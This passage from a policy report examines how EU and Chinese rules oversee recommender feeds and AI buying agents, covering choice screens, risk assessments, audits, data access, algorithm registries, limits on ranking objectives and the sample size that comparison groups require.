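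Opting out of profiling changes a person's feed but may not make it safer. The Facebook and Instagram experiment found that people who switch to a chronological feed spend less time on the platform, but they don't necessarily see better posts. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), a study that controlled which timeline Twitter users saw, found that the algorithm showed them less news but may have made that news more politically moderate.

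A choice screen makes everyone pick an option before starting, so no option benefits from being preselected. Because defaults strongly affect decisions, more people would probably choose a non-profiled feed this way than by searching for it in the settings. A choice screen is a short ranked list, so a regulator should require a random order and neutral descriptions. Choice screens also suit agents, and the proposed Digital Fairness Act would use them when shoppers decide which purchases to confirm.

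*Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (Busch, Fletcher and Ledger, 2026) suggests safe defaults, especially for minors, that are not too easy to switch off. It also warns that intrusive rules could drive vulnerable users to less safe services. TikTok and Snapchat were among the companies that supported the project, but the recommendation on defaults probably goes further than either would want.

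### Risk assessments

Very large platforms' annual risk assessments describe many safeguards but give little evidence that they work. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), a review by two European civil society groups, examined how the assessments published in November 2025 covered elections and public debate. The groups found no baseline figures, no measurable outcomes and no comparison with what would have happened without the safeguards.

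According to TikTok's 2025 report, 2,619,937 EU users had filtered out keywords or hashtags. Social Media Today puts TikTok's European audience at 170 million in the first half of that year, so about 1.5% of users had set up these filters. Isola objects that such figures measure how many people use the filters, not how well they work. Even a much higher share wouldn't show that the filters kept unwanted videos away.

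The companies have better data than they publish. An internal TikTok study found that 19% of users aged 13 to 15, and 25% of those aged 16 and 17, were active between midnight and 5am. Yet SCL reports that, in the European Commission's preliminary view, TikTok's risk assessment disregarded how long children use the app at night and how often people open it.

Platforms can choose their own methods, which is part of the problem. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) notes that regulators had issued no guidance on how to assess systemic risk, and *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) still described such methods as missing in September 2026. Requiring a short list of figures, such as night-time use by age, would leave room to report other risks, whereas a rigid template could hide risks that nobody had anticipated, as Liberties and EPD acknowledge about the first round. The duty to assess systemic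 risk already covers one conversational system, ChatGPT.

### Independent audits

Each very large platform must also pay an independent firm to audit its compliance every year. Solarova and colleagues examined four reports from the first round, covering YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing staff and repeating procedures. These methods work well for an accounting control that stays the same from day to day, but they are less suited to a model that the company constantly retrains.

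Auditors tested the same duty, to let users change how a feed ranks posts, in different ways. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the options, but didn't report how much difference the change made. Meta's auditors confirmed that the option existed and was "directly and easily accessible", but an Amsterdam court later ordered Meta to make its feeds that aren't based on profiling easier to reach. TikTok's auditors said they couldn't get enough evidence about all the changes to the system during the year. TikTok received a negative conclusion and the others positive ones, so the worst result came from the auditors who admitted the limits of their testing.

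The second round of audits had better results. KPMG, which was TikTok's auditor in the first round, reviewed 23 reports from 2025 and found no negative opinions on recommender systems. A year earlier, the share of negative opinions had been between 13% and 25%, depending on the duty. Platforms may have improved, but a clean opinion on one duty is weak evidence that a platform complies with it. X's auditors gave it no negative opinion on any individual duty, yet at about the same time the Commission fined it for breaching three. The auditors did give X a negative opinion overall, because of the number of open investigations.

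Auditors can judge design when they choose to. In 2025, auditors gave one platform a negative opinion on deceptive interfaces because of its infinite scroll and time-limited offers. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to add tests with simulated users, which would at least examine what the algorithm does. Auditors would have to repeat these tests, since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier results were hard to reproduce and soon went out of date.

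### Data access and registries

EU rules in force since 29 October 2025 allow vetted researchers to request internal data from very large platforms. The 2025 audits provide little evidence of how well this works, because platforms received no requests during the audit period and auditors did not test the main provisions at about half of the platforms. Access to public data has already caused disputes. Slaughter and May's *TikTok and Meta found to have breached DSA* reports the Commission's preliminary view that both companies' procedures left researchers with partial or unreliable data.

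Researchers would often learn more from the results of a company's own randomised tests than from millions of viewing records, because even with good access to data, they could tell how a ranking affects people only if the data came from an experiment.

China's algorithm registry covers both ranking systems and chatbots. In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations by November 2025, nearly nine in ten of them for generative AI. Companies file a security self-assessment using a template for their type of algorithm, and the template for recommendation and ranking focuses on bias, manipulation and user autonomy. The public sees little more than each algorithm's name, type and purpose, in Word files that the regulator releases in batches.

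The registry controls access to the market, since a company that doesn't file may be unable to launch and some app stores now require a registration number. This doesn't show that it has made any feed less manipulative. Pi and colleagues didn't assess its effectiveness, and they doubt whether officials can fully verify such detailed filings. Companies have ten working days to report a change, but Instagram can change its ranking within hours, so a registry entry for a system like that could describe a version that no longer runs.

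### Tools built for agents

Buying agents are new, so the case for action logs, human approval and incident reports still rests largely on reasoning and experience with similar prompts. That experience suggests asking for approval sparingly. An internal TikTok study found that 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the videos telling them to take a break. A shopper whose agent asks her to approve every small, routine purchase may soon approve them without reading. Asking only about expensive or unusual ones would probably protect her better.

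A log should record what the agent saw as well as what it did. If a shopping agent's log lists only the purchase, an investigator can't tell whether the agent compared forty pairs of earbuds or bought the first pair in a marketplace's list of paid placements.

Human reviewers cannot approve every decision in a feed. If 20 million people each see 100 posts a day, there are 2 billion placements to review. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would get through 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, so the company would need almost 700,000 reviewers every day. Even then, a reviewer would usually find nothing wrong with a single sad video, because the harm the Commission alleges at TikTok comes from the sequence of videos.

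The three tools can still work for ranking if they apply to the system's design and overall results:

| Tool | For a buying agent | For a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | What the agent saw, chose and paid | Each version of the objective, weights and filters, with samples of the resulting feeds |
| Human approval | The user confirms expensive or unusual purchases | A named manager approves changes to the objective and its limits |
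| Incident report | A wrong purchase or payment | A rise in a harmful outcome above a set level |

### Limits on the objective

Companies already set numerical limits on changes to their apps. Besides TikTok's 5% limit on lost viewing time, Chapman and Steinberg report a Meta document, cited by plaintiffs, that allowed ranking changes to worsen safety by up to 0.24% for teenagers and 0.1% for the general population. A regulator could also set limits, for example by forbidding any change that raises teenagers' late-night use by more than a certain amount. Instagram's automated search could then keep adjusting the weights within that limit without a person approving every setting.

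Limits on individual changes can miss harm that builds up gradually. If each of ten changes raises the share of teenagers using an app compulsively at night by 0.1 percentage points, each would stay within a limit of 0.2 points, but together they would raise the share by a full point. To detect the combined effect, a company could keep a randomly chosen comparison group on a simpler ranking for a year or more and report the difference to the regulator. Twitter's long-running comparison group, which had a chronological feed, shows that a platform can do this.

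### How large the comparison group must be

Suppose a video app has 2 million teenage users in the EU, and a regulator wants to know whether its ranking increases compulsive use at night. Meta has measured something similar on Instagram, where an internal presentation reported that 11.7% of American teenage users showed at least one sign of problematic use between midnight and 4am, such as many sessions of under 15 seconds or very frequent notification checks.

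The app moves a random group of teenagers to a ranking that ignores viewing time and keeps all safety features and notifications the same for everyone. Notifications matter because 33% of teenagers' Instagram sessions in those hours began with one.

Half a percentage point is a reasonable smallest effect to look for, since it would represent 10,000 of the app's teenagers. When the comparison group is much smaller than the rest of the users, the number of people it needs is roughly

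n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected rate and d is the smallest effect worth detecting. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. With Instagram's rate,

n = 7.84 × 0.117 × 0.883 / 0.005² ≈ 32,400

A group of 1% of the teenagers, or 20,000, would be too small. A group of 2%, or 40,000, would be large enough.

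| Smallest effect, in percentage points | Teenagers it represents | Comparison group needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | About 2,000 |
| 1 | 20,000 | About 8,100 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | About 32,400 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | More users than the app has |

Detecting an effect half as large takes a group four times as large. Even splitting all 2 million teenagers into two equal groups wouldn't reliably detect the smallest effect in the table, because that comparison could pick up only differences of about 0.13 points or more. Checking a single change against the 0.2-point limit would take a group of about 230,000. A regulator that skips this calculation may set a limit that nobody can enforce.

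If the rate were 11.7% under the normal ranking and 11.2% in the comparison group, the best estimate would be that the normal ranking adds half a percentage point. Teenagers who leave the app should still be counted, because the ranking may be why they left. The regulator should name the main outcome in advance, since a company that tests twenty unaffected outcomes can expect about one false alarm.

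As in the feed experiments, the true effect could be larger than the measured one, because the normal ranking has already influenced existing users and what creators make, and because teenagers in the two groups would send each other videos. Assigning teenagers to a group when they join would avoid the problem of old habits, though the group would take longer to fill.

### The costs

Some people in the comparison group would get worse recommendations. If the simpler ranking cut their viewing by 20%, and the app applied it to 2% of all users, total viewing would fall by 0.4%. The loss might be smaller. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed reduces engagement on average, but increases it in about a third of months. A greater danger is that a company withholds a protection from some users to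 measure its effect, as TikTok did with the control group that included Chase Nasca. A regulator should let companies give the comparison group a simpler ranking, but never a less safe one.

Small companies would bear a heavier burden. An app with 200,000 teenage users would need to include about 40,000 of them, a fifth of the total, to detect the same half-point effect. Several small apps could run the same test and pool their results, or a regulator could accept that small apps will detect only large effects.

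The comparison raises fewer privacy concerns than individual logs do. The regulator needs only two totals and two rates, whereas a detailed log of one teenager's viewing could reveal depression or an eating disorder. Companies could keep short samples of feeds for inspection, with the names removed.

Platforms can also game any published measure. Teenagers' weekday use of Instagram peaks between 9pm and midnight, so an app judged on use after midnight could improve its score by sending more notifications at 11pm, without teenagers going to bed any earlier. A regulator could make this harder by adding secondary measures without notice and asking a random sample of teenagers how they slept. Some of the money platforms already pay for annual audits could go towards measuring outcomes this way instead of checking documents.
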